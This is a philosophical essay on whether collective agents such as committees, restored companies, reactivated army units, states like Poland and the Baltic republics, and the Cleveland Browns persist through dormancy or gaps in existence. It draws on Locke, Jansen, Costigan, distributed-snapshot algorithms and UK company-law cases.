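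An agent is dormant if it is neither acting nor ready to act, but its charter, records and commitments still stand. The loan committee is dormant during its silence. An urgent application would lie unopened on the doormat, but nobody has repealed the charter, the minute book is in the secretary's cupboard, and the borrower has not released the committee from its promise.

Finally, people may try to re-establish an agent after it ceases to exist. Suppose the town council dissolves the committee and cancels its charter, and a new council reverses the decision three years later. If the committee that then meets is the original one, it has had a gap in its existence.

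Dormancy raises a doubt about agency that idleness does not. The idle committee passes Pettit's test, because there is a fact about how it would respond to new situations. But the dormant committee, in the second year of its silence, wouldn't respond to a new applicant. It would respond if somebody got the members together again, but many collections of people would become agents if somebody organised them, and that doesn't make them agents now. So perhaps the dormant committee exists but is not currently an agent. Being an agent would then be like being a student. Someone who leaves university stops being a student without ceasing to exist, and can become a student again later.

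Costigan (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Organized Groups With a Look Toward Corporate Moral Responsibility*, uses two basketball teams to distinguish dormancy from a gap in existence. One university disbands its team in a budget crisis and recruits new players when the money returns. Costigan thinks this team stopped existing and the same team then came back. At another university, all the players graduate in the same summer, and the new recruits don't enrol until autumn. Costigan concludes that this team existed all summer, because although it had no members for several months, it still had a coach, the recruits intended to join it, and the athletic department had as many teams as before.

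Costigan makes the same claim about the United States Supreme Court. If all nine Justices retired before anyone could replace them, the structure of the federal government would be unchanged, and the Court's powers would remain for the next Justices to exercise. He compares this to the presidency, which continued to exist between Kennedy's assassination and Johnson's swearing-in. Similarly, if a baseball team lost its players, staff and owner, the league could still sell or abolish it, so the team would still exist. Costigan infers that organised groups are abstract artifacts that need founders to begin but can continue without members.

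These examples show fairly convincingly that a group can be empty for a time. But a Court with no Justices cannot decide a case, so on Pettit's test it persists as a group but not as an agent. In each example, an athletic department, a league or a government outside the group keeps its place open. The town council might do this for the loan committee. If five friends founded the committee privately and have all stopped thinking about it, its survival depends on whether a social status can last when nobody is attending to it.

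### Sleep and forgetting

Jansen holds that social things exist because people collectively accept that something has a certain status. This might suggest that the status disappears whenever people stop thinking about it. He uses money to argue that it doesn't. Suppose someone takes a euro coin to the moon and everybody forgets about it. It is still money, he thinks, for three reasons:

- People accept coins by type, so nobody ever had to think about this coin in particular.
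- If the coin lost its status, it would regain it as soon as an astronaut found it. It would be strange for a thing to go through such changes while nobody knew that it was there.
- If inattention could destroy the status of a coin, then all money would vanish if everybody happened to fall asleep for the same hour.

The point about types doesn't apply to the loan committee, because its founders set up one particular committee rather than every body of a certain pattern, but the rest of the argument does. If the whole town sleeps through the same hour, it would be odd to say that the committee ceased to exist at three in the morning and that a committee appeared at four. A likely explanation is that people accept a charter in the way they know their own address, even when they aren't thinking about it. Jansen adds that a group can accept a rule implicitly, without any member being able to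 state it.

Sleep leaves people's dispositions as they were, so the example supports only the claim that an idle committee survives. Jansen considers the more serious case of forgetting. Adam and Eve take their marriage vows, and a few seconds later a cosmic accident wipes out everyone's memory of the past hour and destroys all the documents. Jansen argues that they are still married. Marriage is made by promises, which create obligations. Adam's obligation to care for Eve survives if she forgets it, because he can explain his behaviour by reminding her of what he promised. It also survives if he forgets it, because we would then blame him twice, once for neglecting Eve and once for forgetting. So obligations don't depend on anyone remembering them, and a marriage can also survive when nobody remembers it.

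The step from Adam's forgetting to everybody's forgetting is not quite as safe as it looks, because the argument drew support from other people's blame, and nobody can blame anyone if nobody remembers. A reader of the story can still make the judgement the characters can't, though, and it doesn't seem wrong to say that Adam and Eve owe each other care and have no way of knowing it.

Suppose a fire destroys the minute book, and the members and the borrower all forget about the loan. By Jansen's reasoning, the promise still stands. A promise needs somebody who owes it, so if the committee's promise stands, the committee seems to exist too. A sceptic could argue in reverse that the committee has ended, so nobody owes the borrower anything. Jansen's argument supports the claim that forgetting doesn't by itself end the committee, but something else may have ended it.

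Jansen accepts that no obligations would remain after the end of all human consciousness, because nobody would be left for them to bind. Yet he thinks money would survive an hour of dreamless sleep all over the world, even though nobody would be conscious then either. The difference is presumably that sleepers can wake up. A committee whose members have all died, and whose seats nobody has the power to fill, seems closer to the end of consciousness than to the hour of sleep.

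### Can a group come back after it has ceased to exist?

Jansen also holds that groups can have gaps in their existence. An association can dissolve and its supporters can found it again, and he thinks Poland, which lost its independence in 1795 and regained it in 1918, is a real example of such a gap. He argues that other things can have them too. When a repairer takes Jansen's clock apart, there is good reason to say that the clock doesn't exist while its parts lie on the bench. But when the repairer puts it back together, it would be strange to say that Jansen owns a new clock. Similarly, his right fist stops existing when he opens his hand and exists again when he closes it.

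One can construct an argument against this, and against the survival of dormant agents too, by combining a principle of John Locke's with a view of agency from the philosophy of biology:

1. An agent is an ongoing activity of self-maintenance, so it exists only while it is keeping itself going.
2. A suspended committee does nothing, so it does nothing to keep itself going.
3. Therefore, a suspended committee does not exist.
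4. If the committee that meets after the suspension were the one that made the promise, that committee would have begun to exist twice.
5. One thing cannot have two beginnings of existence.
6. Therefore, the committee that meets after the suspension is not the one that made the promise.

If the town has abolished the committee, we don't need a theory of agency to establish step 3, and the argument depends on premise 5. If the committee is dormant, the argument also needs premise 1.

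*Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (Soto and Sonnenschein, 2025) defends a view of agency like the one in premise 1. It quotes the philosopher Alvaro Moreno's definition of an autonomous system as one that "actively maintains its identity", and adds that an agent must also act on its surroundings for its own benefit. Organisms, unlike inert objects, are always active. They have to find food, avoid being eaten and keep making their own components. This makes premise 1 plausible for animals, because a rabbit that stops maintaining itself soon becomes a carcass. The premise is also somewhat plausible for committees, which tend to fall apart unless somebody fills vacancies, keeps the accounts and reminds people to turn up.

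Premise 5 comes from *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter of Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. Locke starts from the claim that two things of the same kind cannot be in the same place at the same time. He adds that when we ask whether something is the same, we are always comparing it with something that existed at a particular time and place. He concludes that "one thing cannot have two beginnings of existence" and that two things cannot share one beginning.

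#### Replies about activity

Premise 1 is hard to apply to suspended committees without also ruling out working ones. Soto and Sonnenschein hold that agency belongs to living things, and that an ecosystem contains agents without being one. They don't discuss committees, but a committee also contains organisms and doesn't make its own material parts. On a strict version of their view, the loan committee was never an agent, even when it was busiest, so suspending it doesn't change whether it is one.

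Someone who wants to object only to suspensions has to relax the view, perhaps by counting filling seats and amending rules as self-maintenance. But nobody does either on an ordinary Sunday night. Unless the committee ceases to exist every Sunday night, some background upkeep must be enough, such as the charter remaining in force or the next meeting being in the secretary's diary. A dormant committee has some of this too. The objector could reply that an agent must at least be able to start again without outside help. That is a reasonable requirement, which only some dormant committees would meet.

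Locke describes a watch as an organisation of parts fitted to a certain end. He contrasts machines with animals, whose movement comes from within and begins together with their organisation. The force that moves a machine comes from outside and is often absent while the parts are in perfect order, so a watch that nobody has wound is still the same watch. The dormant committee is similar, since its charter and records are in order and it needs only somebody to call a meeting.

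Much therefore depends on whether a committee is more like a watch or a rabbit. *Locke on Personal Identity*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that on Locke's view we have to settle what a kind of thing is before we ask what keeps a thing of that kind the same. He gives persons a different criterion of identity from animals. He allows that we may have no thoughts in sound sleep, but says that the same consciousness makes someone the same person today as yesterday, "with a long or a short sleep between". So he didn't think a break in a person's thinking ended the person. If a committee's records do for it roughly what memory does for a person, his account of persons leaves more room for suspension than premise 5 suggests.

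There is also a gap between premise 1 and step 3. If an agent must be active, the silent committee is not an agent during its silence. This would mean that the committee doesn't exist during that time only if a committee can't exist without being an agent, and Costigan's empty groups suggest that one can exist without being an agent. On this reply, nothing begins twice, because one committee exists throughout and is an agent both before and after the silence.

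Even someone who thinks that a committee is an activity can allow it to stop and start. Jansen discusses a chess game that the players adjourn overnight. When they continue the next day, they resume the same game, so the two sessions make up one game. He contrasts this with re-enactment, as when people stage a famous battle every year and each staging is a new event. The objector has to explain why a committee's activity could not be adjourned like a chess game. For an organism, the obvious explanation is that a body that stops maintaining itself soon decays beyond repair, but a committee's charter can be stored without decaying in this way.

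#### Replies about beginnings

None of this helps a committee that has ceased to exist altogether. To defend its return, one has to reject or reinterpret premise 5.

Locke's own argument for the principle seems incomplete. Even if one thing cannot be in two places at once, a committee that begins in 1990, ends in 1995 and begins again in 1998 never is. To rule out such a committee, Locke would need to assume that a thing must be traceable along an unbroken path, which Jansen denies. Locke's starting point is also not very promising for committees, because the loan committee and the library committee could have the same five members and meet on the same evening at the same table without either keeping the other out.

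The phrase "beginning of existence" is also ambiguous. If it means the first moment at which a thing exists, then nothing has two beginnings, but a committee with a gap has only one, in 1990, and returns in 1998. If it means any change from not existing to existing, then a committee with a gap has two beginnings, but premise 5 just amounts to the claim that there are no gaps, and someone who believes in gaps has been given no reason to accept it.

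Another reply uses temporal parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Parts* introduces the idea with a person whose feet are on the floor and whose head is in the air above, so she is in two places by having a part in each. If things also have parts at different times, as perdurance theorists believe, then a committee might have one part before 1995 and another after 1998. A gap in time would be no stranger than the sea between two islands of one country. But as with Effingham's sets, one could just as well combine the loan committee before 1995 with a football team after 1998. Something else has to make the later part belong to the same committee as the earlier one.

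Jansen's examples are less decisive than they look. One could say that the clock in pieces on the repairer's bench still exists but is dormant, just as a tent still exists when it is folded in its bag. One could also say that a fist is only a hand in a certain position, not a separate thing. A harder case would be a clock whose parts spent a year inside several other clocks before the repairer reassembled it. It is much less natural to say that this clock existed during the year, yet I suspect many owners would still call it their old clock.

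So gaps in existence seem possible, or at least the argument from beginnings doesn't rule them out. It is harder to say when a group has come back rather than acquired a successor. Jansen thinks this is often up to the later group, within limits set by other people and the logic of identity.

### When only some of the members stop

A collective agent can also stop in part. Suppose the loan committee's charter sets a quorum of three, so a vote counts only if at least three members attend. The committee can then act with any two members absent, but not with three.

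The absence of two members can still make a great difference. Recall that the committee votes separately on whether the borrower can repay and whether the loan serves the fund's purposes. A accepts both conditions, B and C accept only the first, and D and E accept only the second, so with all five present the committee lends. If only three attend, there are ten possible combinations:

| Who attends | Can he repay? | Does it serve the fund? | Result |
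|---|---|---|---|
| A, one of B and C, one of D and E (4 combinations) | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | lend |
| A, B and C | yes, 3 to 0 | no, 1 to 2 | refuse |
| A, D and E | no, 1 to 2 | yes, 3 to 0 | refuse |
| B and C, one of D and E (2 combinations) | yes, 2 to 1 | no, 1 to 2 | refuse |
| D and E, one of B and C (2 combinations) | no, 1 to 2 | yes, 2 to 1 | refuse |

In six of the ten combinations of three members, the committee refuses a loan that it would have granted at full strength. The refusal depends on who attends, but nobody would conclude that a different committee had made it, because the charter makes the decision of any three members the decision of the committee.

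When fewer than three members attend, the loan committee cannot decide anything. If the missing members are on holiday, they still occupy their seats, so even an account that requires every position to be filled gives no reason to think that the committee has ended. If they have resigned, such an account implies that it has. Fine's treatment of structure avoids this result. He suggests that a single-parent family can have the same structure as a two-parent family, except that one position has a "null value", meaning that nobody occupies it. Similarly, the committee can keep its five-seat structure while three seats are empty. This fits the purpose of a quorum rule, which is to prevent a committee from voting when too few members attend. There would be no need for this if the committee no longer existed.

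Who can fill the empty seats matters more. Suppose that three members have resigned and that only the committee itself can appoint new ones, by a vote. The two remaining members cannot hold a valid vote, so the committee can never restore its own quorum. If the town council makes the appointments instead, the committee could be working again within a week. Someone who thinks that an agent must be able to restart itself will say that the self-appointing committee has ended. But suppose a court appoints a third member, and the three resume work. It seems natural to say that the court has revived the committee's activity, much as somebody winds a stopped watch, and that the three members must now keep the promise to the borrower. If nobody has the power to appoint, there may be little practical difference between a committee that can never act again and one that no longer exists.

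Members can also pause in turn, so that no two are ever active together. Suppose the committee stops meeting and instead posts a voting sheet from one member to the next. A enters her votes on the two conditions and sends the sheet to B, who does the same and sends it to C. The secretary counts the votes when the sheet gets back to him. The result is the same as at a full meeting, and the procedure can handle new applicants and circumstances equally well, so the committee should still pass Pettit's test.

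Chandy and Lamport's *Distributed Snapshots* (1985) describes a simple computer system in which two processes pass a single token back and forth. The system has four possible states: the token is with the first process, on its way to the second, with the second, or on its way back. While the token is in transit, neither process has it, and nothing can happen until it arrives. Similarly, while the voting sheet is on its way from one committee member to another, no member has anything to do, even though the committee is halfway through a decision.

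An agent does not seem to need to be active at every moment. If it did, the committee would stop existing each time somebody posted the sheet. The same seems true of an AI agent whose components never run at the same time. The five members are one agent because each continues from what the previous one did, and because the charter combines the results. Five strangers who happened to write down their opinions of the same borrower on successive days would not be a committee.

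### What has to survive a pause

It is difficult to tell whether a committee has stopped when a decision can still be in the post. Suppose the secretary telephones all five members to find out. A has nothing to do because she posted the voting sheet to B that morning, and B has nothing to do because it hasn't reached him. All five truthfully report that they are idle, but the next day the sheet arrives and B starts work.

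Knowing what to save is also difficult. Blanton's lecture slides, *Global States* (2021), give hibernating a laptop as an example of why one might record a system's state. The record has to be "logically instantaneous", as if it captured everything at a single moment. A single machine can usually simulate this, but it is hard for a system whose parts work at their own pace and communicate by messages.

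Chandy and Lamport treat a distributed system as a collection of processes connected by channels. Its global state consists of the states of all its processes and channels, where a channel's state is the sequence of messages sent along it but not yet received. They compare recording this global state to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. The scene is too large for one photograph, so several photographers must each capture part of it. They cannot all take their pictures at exactly the same instant or ask the birds to keep still, but the pictures must fit together into a meaningful whole.

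Suppose the loan fund has two branches with separate cash boxes, one containing 60 and the other 40. The first branch posts 10 to the second. Until the envelope arrives, there is 50 in the first box, 40 in the second and 10 in the post. A careless clerk can get this wrong in either direction:

- He counts the first box before the 10 leaves it, and then records the envelope in the post and the money in the second box. His total is 60 + 10 + 40 = 110.
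- He checks the post before the envelope leaves, finds nothing, and then counts both boxes while the envelope is on its way. His total is 50 + 0 + 40 = 90.

Every entry was correct when the clerk made it, but the fund has never contained 110 or 90. If the branches closed and later reopened using either record, they would create or destroy 10.

Chandy and Lamport describe the error by counting messages. Let *n* be the number of messages the sender has sent along a channel when we record the sender, and *n*′ the number it has sent when we record the channel. A consistent record requires *n* = *n*′. The clerk who got 110 had *n* = 0 and *n*′ = 1, because he recorded the first branch before the envelope left and the post afterwards. The clerk who got 90 had *n* = 1 and *n*′ = 0. The number of messages received along the channel must likewise be the same when we record the receiver as when we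 record the channel. A consistent record therefore never includes the receipt of a message without its dispatch.

To achieve this without stopping the system, the processes send each other markers, which are special messages that separate what belongs in the record from what comes later. In the case of the two branches, the procedure could go as follows:

1. The second branch records the 40 in its box and sends a marker to the first branch.
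2. The first branch, which has already posted the 10, receives the marker. It records the 50 in its box, notes that no money was on its way from the second branch, and sends back a marker of its own.
3. The second branch receives the envelope. It has already recorded its box but hasn't yet received the first branch's marker, so it records the 10 as money in transit.
4. The first branch's marker arrives, and the second branch closes its record of the post.

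The record totals 50 + 40 + 10 = 100. The method assumes that messages arrive in the order the branches sent them. If the marker overtook the envelope, the second branch would close its record too early and the 10 would be missing. Leue (2001) explains that the branches can make their records at different times because the state of the channel accounts for the difference.

A consistent record may still describe a state the system was never in. Suppose the first branch records its 60, sends a marker and then posts the 10. Before the marker arrives, the second branch posts 5 to the first, leaving itself with 35. When the marker arrives, the second branch records the 35 and replies with its own marker, which travels behind the 5. The record shows 60 at the first branch, 35 at the second and 5 in the post. The total is right, but by the time the second branch held 35, the first held only 50.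 *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) also points out that the method cannot guarantee that the system actually passed through the recorded state.

Chandy and Lamport prove that this is harmless for their purposes, because the system could have gone from its state at the start of the recording to the recorded state, and from there to its state at the end. In the example, the two branches posted their envelopes independently, so the 5 could have left before the 10 with the same result. If the fund closes and restarts from this record, it resumes from a state it was never in. Calling it a different fund for that reason would be too strict, just as a committee does not become a new one when its members rely on minutes that list two unrelated decisions in the wrong order.

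The secretary can use the same kind of record to check whether the committee has stopped. If a consistent record shows that every member is idle and nothing is in the post, the committee had stopped by the time the recording finished. If it shows anything else, she can conclude only that the committee had not stopped when the recording began.

A collective agent may have no single latest record to restart from. *Complete CALM* (2026) describes two participants who each make a change and then take a snapshot, without exchanging any messages in between. Each snapshot can include its own participant's change and omit the other's. Both snapshots are consistent, and neither is an earlier version of the other. If each branch of the loan fund approved a loan and then compiled a record without contacting the other, restarting from either record alone would lose the other branch's approval.

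Computer systems often restart from records that leave something out. *Phoebe* (2022) describes how systems that process streams of data save their global state at intervals, including the messages in transit, and return to the last saved state after a failure. Suppose the loan committee saves its state on Monday, promises a second loan on Tuesday, and loses all its papers and memories of that promise on Wednesday. It restarts from Monday's record. If Jansen is right about Adam and Eve, and this is still the same committee, it owes the second borrower a loan that appears nowhere in its records. The neighbouring town could obtain a perfect copy of Monday's record, install five members of its own and continue from the same point, and it would owe neither borrower anything.

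## Companies, regiments, states and teams that stopped and came back

Unlike the town's loan committee, many real organisations have someone whose job is to decide whether the group that resumes after a long gap is the same one that stopped. A registrar or a court decides whether a dissolved company may return, an army's historians decide which past a revived regiment can claim, and a sports league decides whose records belong to which team. They have to decide whether or not philosophers agree on a criterion.

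If Jansen is right that groups exist because people accept them as having a certain status, then the rules for removing and restoring that status are at least relevant to whether a restored group is the same one. Officials' verdicts don't prove numerical identity, though, because an official may find it convenient to treat a new body as an old one.

### Companies

A British company begins to exist when the registrar of companies registers it. If the registrar later concludes that it is no longer operating, often because nobody has filed its accounts, the registrar can strike it off the register and dissolve it. Under section 1012 of the *Companies Act 2006*, its property then becomes *bona vacantia*, or ownerless property, and normally belongs to the Crown. The Crown takes the company's property and rights but not its liabilities, according to *Bona vacantia*, guidance from the accountancy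 body ACCA. Anyone the company owed money therefore has no debtor, at least for now.

The same Act sets out two ways to restore the company. Under section 1024, a former director or member can apply to the registrar within six years. The registrar must restore the company if it was operating when it was struck off, the Crown consents to give up any property, and the applicant brings the records up to date and deals with certain unpaid penalties. Under section 1029, a court can restore the company, and many more people can apply, including creditors and anyone with a potential legal claim against the company. The limit is again usually six years, but there is no limit if the applicant wants to sue for personal injury and that claim is still in time.

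Sections 1028 and 1032 give both procedures the same general effect. A restored company is "deemed to have continued in existence", as though nobody had ever dissolved it or struck it off. The Court of Appeal's *Peaktone Ltd v Joddrell* (2012) shows what this can mean for somebody who makes a claim during the gap:

- **31 March 2009.** The registrar strikes off and dissolves a company called Peaktone. Any property it still has passes to the Crown, under an equivalent section of the earlier Companies Act.
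- **24 August 2009.** Kenneth Joddrell, a former employee, issues a claim against Peaktone for hearing loss, which he blames on noise at work.
- **4 January 2010.** Peaktone's former accountants tell his solicitors that the company has been dissolved and therefore cannot complete the court's forms.
- **10 June 2010.** A court restores Peaktone at Joddrell's request.
- **18 June 2010.** Peaktone applies to have his claim thrown out.

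Joddrell tried to sue Peaktone in August 2009, when the company did not exist. A district judge threw out the claim as an abuse of process, but a more senior judge reinstated it, and the Court of Appeal agreed with him. Peaktone's later restoration had made the claim valid retrospectively, so the law now treats Joddrell as having sued the company in August 2009.

Restoring a company does not reverse everything that happened while it was struck off. Three Stone's *Bridgehouse (Bradford No. 2) Ltd v BAE Systems Plc*, a barristers' note, describes a company that existed solely to buy two commercial sites for £93 million and had no other assets. Its contract with BAE allowed BAE to withdraw if the registrar struck the company off. The registrar did so on 31 May 2016, BAE gave notice two days later, and the registrar restored the company on 28 July.

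The company argued that BAE's reason for withdrawing had disappeared, since the law now treated the company as never having been struck off. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's summary of the case (2020), Mrs Justice Cockerill disagreed, holding that restoration undoes the automatic consequences of dissolution but not the decisions that other people make because of it. The contract had ended because BAE ended it, not because the company was struck off, and BAE would have been taking a strange risk if a later restoration could turn its lawful notice into a breach.

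The company also argued that it should have had a reasonable time to get back on the register before BAE could withdraw. A short absence would then not have counted, just as a committee's lunch break doesn't. But the judge thought the contract could hardly have been clearer, and it allowed no such delay.

#### Does "deemed" state a fact?

After the restoration, a court will hold that Peaktone existed in August 2009 for the purposes of Joddrell's claim. The company may really have existed then, or its existence may be a useful legal fiction.

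One argument for taking the answer literally is that companies are created by law. A company has no nature of its own that could conflict with its legal status, whereas whales would still be mammals if a law deemed them to be fish. If Parliament provides that Peaktone existed in August 2009, it is hard to see what further fact it could have got wrong.

But the law had already treated Peaktone as not existing in the same month. Its former accountants were right when they wrote that it had been dissolved, and a later court order could not change that. Section 1034 also allows the Crown to sell a dissolved company's property, and the sale stands even if the company returns. The Crown must then pay the company what it received, or the property's value if it received nothing, less its reasonable costs. If the company had literally existed and owned the property throughout, the Crown would have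 sold something that belonged to somebody else.

Courts also describe deeming rules as fictions. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2020) reports a case about a tax law that treated certain employees as self-employed. The Supreme Court called this a "statutory fiction" and held that it should be followed only as far as its purpose required. The taxpayer could therefore still count as an employee under an international tax treaty.

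The UK Supreme Court's *Bilta (UK) Ltd (in liquidation) and others v Tradition Financial Services Ltd* (2025) applied similar reasoning to restored companies. Two companies, Nathanael and Inline, took part in a tax fraud in 2009, and their directors then abandoned them. According to Gatehouse Chambers' *Bilta (UK) Ltd (in liquidation) and others (Respondents) v Tradition Financial Services* (2025), the registrar had dissolved both by February 2011. Nathanael was restored in March 2012 and Inline in June 2015.

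In November 2017 the companies sued a broker for helping with the fraud. The usual six-year limit had passed, so they had to show that they could not reasonably have discovered the fraud before 8 November 2011. Neither company existed on that date. They argued that the law should treat them as having existed then without any directors, so nobody could have discovered the fraud on their behalf.

The Supreme Court held that the law deems a restored company to have existed, and "nothing more and nothing less", so whether it would have had directors depends on evidence of what would have happened without the dissolution. The two companies had offered no such evidence, so they lost. An ICLR report of the Court of Appeal's decision in the same case describes the period of dissolution as "enforced non-existence" and explains that a company should not be better off than if it had never been dissolved.

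The court's treatment of the missing directors is strong evidence that Inline's deemed existence is a fiction. If Inline had really existed in 2013, there would be a fact about who ran it that year, but we can only ask who would have run it.

But the fiction concerns the gap, so the restored company may still actually be the same as the old one. Sections 1028 and 1032 use "the company" throughout, as if there were only ever one. The company doesn't have to keep its name, either. Under section 1033, if somebody else has taken the name, the company can return under another one or use its registered number as a temporary name.

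A court can restore a company for a personal injury claim however long ago it was dissolved, as long as the claim is within its time limit. Treating every company that can be restored as merely dormant would avoid a gap in its existence, but it would also imply that many companies everyone takes to be gone still exist.

On the most natural reading, Peaktone stopped existing in March 2009 and started again in June 2010, and the law then treated it, for most purposes, as if it had existed throughout. A sceptic could reply that the restored Peaktone was a new company to which the law attached the old one's past. The cases can't refute this, because courts would decide every case the same way if it were true, but nothing in the Act suggests it.

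### Regiments and other army units

The United States Army can stop a unit in two ways. When it inactivates a unit, it reassigns the soldiers and equipment but keeps the unit on its official rolls, ready to be filled with new people. When it disbands a unit, it removes the unit from the rolls and intends the removal to be permanent except in extraordinary circumstances. The difference is similar to that between a dormant town committee and one the town has abolished.

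An Army unit can recover its history even after the Army disbands it. *Lineage Terms*, a glossary of Army terms, defines reconstituting a unit as restoring it to the rolls after the Army has disbanded or demobilised it. The unit may get a new designation, but it "retains its former history, lineage, and honors".

The US Army inactivated the 10th Mountain Division in 1945, activated it in 1948 as the 10th Infantry Division, inactivated it again in 1958, and brought it back under its mountain name in 1985. Few of its soldiers in 1985 could have served in the Second World War, but the division claims the wartime campaigns in Italy as its own.

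According to the U.S. Army Center of Military History, units once decided for themselves which battles to embroider on their colours, and they often disagreed about what counted as a battle and what was only a skirmish. By the 1920s the Army wanted a common standard, so it created an office to research units' histories impartially, often by tracing them through several changes of name. The office's modern equivalent maintains the official rolls and issues lineage and honors certificates, which the Center describes as legal documents. Each certificate outlines a unit's organisational changes, campaigns and decorations.

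The honours don't reliably show which unit did what. Battalions of one regiment can share an honour that only one of them earned, and the Army uses a special device to mark the battalions that earned it. A battalion can therefore display an honour without claiming to have fought for it, and one has to check its lineage to find out whether it was there.

Suppose the Army inactivates a battalion and sends all its soldiers to another base, where they form a battalion with a different number. Ten years later, it reactivates the old battalion with recruits who have never met those soldiers. Under the Army's rules, the recruits belong to the old battalion and the veterans left it. Anyone who thinks a group is its members will say the veterans are still the old battalion and the recruits are a new one.

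The Army might reply that it creates units by order and can revive them by order. But it also has a reason to preserve lineages that is unrelated to numerical identity, since recruits may fight better if they have a history to live up to. Its verdict is therefore weaker evidence than the law on companies, where a mistake about which company is which could cost somebody a lot of money.

The British Army uses the term "suspended animation" for units that have no soldiers but have not been disbanded. In 1994 it placed the 2nd Battalion of the Grenadier Guards in suspended animation, and a smaller unit, Nijmegen Company, took over the battalion's colours and traditions. The term suggests that the battalion still exists in some sense. But the arrangement also shows that a unit's traditions need people to maintain them, and that those people can belong to a different unit.

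### States

Austria, Prussia and Russia divided the last of Poland's territory in 1795, and Poland regained its independence in 1918. The Poland of 1918 had a different territory, population and constitution. Jansen asks why we still regard it as the old Poland re-established, and answers, "Simply because the Polish say so." On his view, the Poles could instead have treated the old state as a mere precursor, which would have made the 1918 state a new one.

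Jansen mentions that a patriotic tradition kept the hope of independence alive, and that the song which became the national anthem has the line that Poland has not yet succumbed. But he thinks this mattered only historically, because a later romantic movement could still have re-established the state even if everyone had stopped feeling Polish for a time.

His view fits how countries count their institutions. France is on its Fifth Republic, and each newly elected German parliament gets a new number, but Americans regard their Senate as one continuing body. It is hard to find a difference in the underlying events that would force people to count in these ways.

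It is less clear how a decision could settle what had already happened. Suppose the Poles had put off the question until 1925. If they then decided that their state was the old one, it must already have been the old one in 1919, because a thing cannot become identical to something partway through its existence. The decision would have to apply retroactively, much as the court order did for Peaktone, and one might suspect that it only settled how people would talk.

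Jansen could answer that, for social things, being the same consists only in being accepted as the same by the right people. But then the Poles' own claim that their state had returned was not enough. He himself points out that anyone who announced the return of an ancient kingdom and claimed its territory would fail, because other people would not accept it. Poland's return in 1918 also depended on other states.

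Jansen's claim that Poland ceased to exist again in 1939 is more doubtful. Its government escaped abroad and eventually settled in London. It commanded troops and made agreements, and Britain and the United States recognised it until July 1945. The government had lost control of its territory but was still making decisions, so it seems better to say that Poland went on existing under occupation.

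#### The Baltic states

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania make a similar claim about a much longer period. The Soviet Union occupied them in June 1940 and annexed them that August. When they regained independence in 1990 and 1991, they held that the republics founded in 1918 had existed in law the whole time, so they did not present themselves as new states or as revived ones.

Much of the evidence for this comes from abroad. In July 1940 Sumner Welles, the acting US Secretary of State, condemned the Soviet takeover of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and the United States never recognised the annexation. The Latvian and Lithuanian legations in Washington stayed open, as did the Estonian consulate in New York. Shortly before the occupation, the Latvian government had given emergency powers to its envoy in London, Kārlis Zariņš, in case it could no longer act for itself. So some people were still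 authorised to speak for the old states. In Pettit's terms the states kept a voice, although their diplomats could not change any laws at home.

Supporters of continuity also argue that the annexation was unlawful, and that a state should not be able to extinguish another by breaking the law. They reject the Soviet claim that the Baltic parliaments asked to join, because the elections of July 1940 took place under occupation and offered voters only one approved list.

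Not every government accepted this. The Soviet Union maintained that the three countries had joined voluntarily, and Russia still disputes that they were occupied. Sweden recognised the annexation, and Australia did so briefly in the 1970s. Britain accepted that the Soviet Union controlled the countries, but not that it had a legal right to them.

A critic can also point out that a state is normally supposed to have a government in control of a territory, and for fifty years none of the three Baltic states had one. On this view, they ended in 1940, and foreign governments refused to admit it because they did not want to reward the Soviet Union.

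The critic's standard may be too strict for a state that already exists. Somalia had no effective central government for much of the 1990s, and other countries did not conclude that it had disappeared. But Somalia was not being governed as part of another country, so it is only partly comparable to states that were.

The Baltic claim is stronger in one respect than a company's retroactive existence. The law did not treat Peaktone as existing while it was dissolved, whereas some governments treated the Baltic states as existing throughout. If a state's existence depends partly on how others treat it, this recognition is evidence of continuity and not just a claim made afterwards. The states seem to have survived as legal persons, though they could hardly act as agents.

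Whether these states had continued to exist mattered for their residents' citizenship. Estonia and Latvia recognised people who had been citizens in 1940, and their descendants, as already citizens, while most people who had settled there under Soviet rule had to apply. Lithuania also claimed unbroken existence but offered citizenship to nearly all its residents, so the claim of continuity allowed the stricter policy but didn't require it.

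### The Cleveland Browns

Unlike the groups in the earlier cases, the Cleveland Browns, an American football team, had a rival group that carried on with their old members. In 1995 their owner, Art Modell, announced that he was moving the team to Baltimore, and the city of Cleveland sued. Under a settlement in February 1996, Modell took the players' contracts and much of the staff to Baltimore, while the Browns' name, colours and records stayed in Cleveland.

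The National Football League treated the Baltimore team, the Ravens, as new, with no history before 1996. It counted the Browns as inactive for the 1996, 1997 and 1998 seasons. In 1999 the Browns returned with a new owner and new players. The league considers them the same team that won the championship in 1964.

On most accounts of what keeps a group the same, the Ravens would be the same team as the old Browns, because they had many of the same players and staff and grew directly out of the organisation that had played in Cleveland the year before. Terrone's account fits the league's verdict better, since the league and the fans kept the old entry for the Browns and opened a new one for the Ravens.

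One could also read the settlement as a division of property. Cleveland most wanted the name and records, Modell most wanted the players, and each side got its first choice. If so, the league settled the dispute without finding out which team was the Browns, and it may not have needed to find out.

Suppose a player had signed a three-year contract with the Browns in 1995. After the move, Baltimore would have owed him his wages, but his wins from 1995 would have been listed under Cleveland. Since the debts and the history went to different places, it is hard to say that the league's record book shows which team has to keep the old team's promises.

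### What carries the organisation across

| Organisation | What links the old and the new | How people treat the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Restored company | Its entry in the register | The law pretends, for most purposes, that there was none |
| US Army unit | Its lineage and honours | The Army records it openly |
| Poland, 1795–1918 | The decision of later Poles, and its acceptance by others | As a gap in existence, on Jansen's view |
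| Baltic states | Recognition by other states, and diplomats abroad | As an occupation, not a gap |
| Cleveland Browns | Their name, colours and records | The league counts three inactive seasons |

A collective agent does not seem to need the same name to survive, since a company or an army unit can return under a different one. Having the same name is not enough either, because then the neighbouring town could take over the loan committee's promises by taking the committee's name. The Browns' name mattered because the league had agreed what would go with it.

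In every case except Poland's, someone outside the organisation kept a place open for it: a registrar, an army office, foreign governments or a league. The weight their decision deserves depends on what they had the power to create. A company exists because the registrar registered it, so restoring the entry can plausibly bring the same company back. A league can create a place in its competition but not the group of people who train and play together, so its decision about who holds the place doesn't settle what became of the group.

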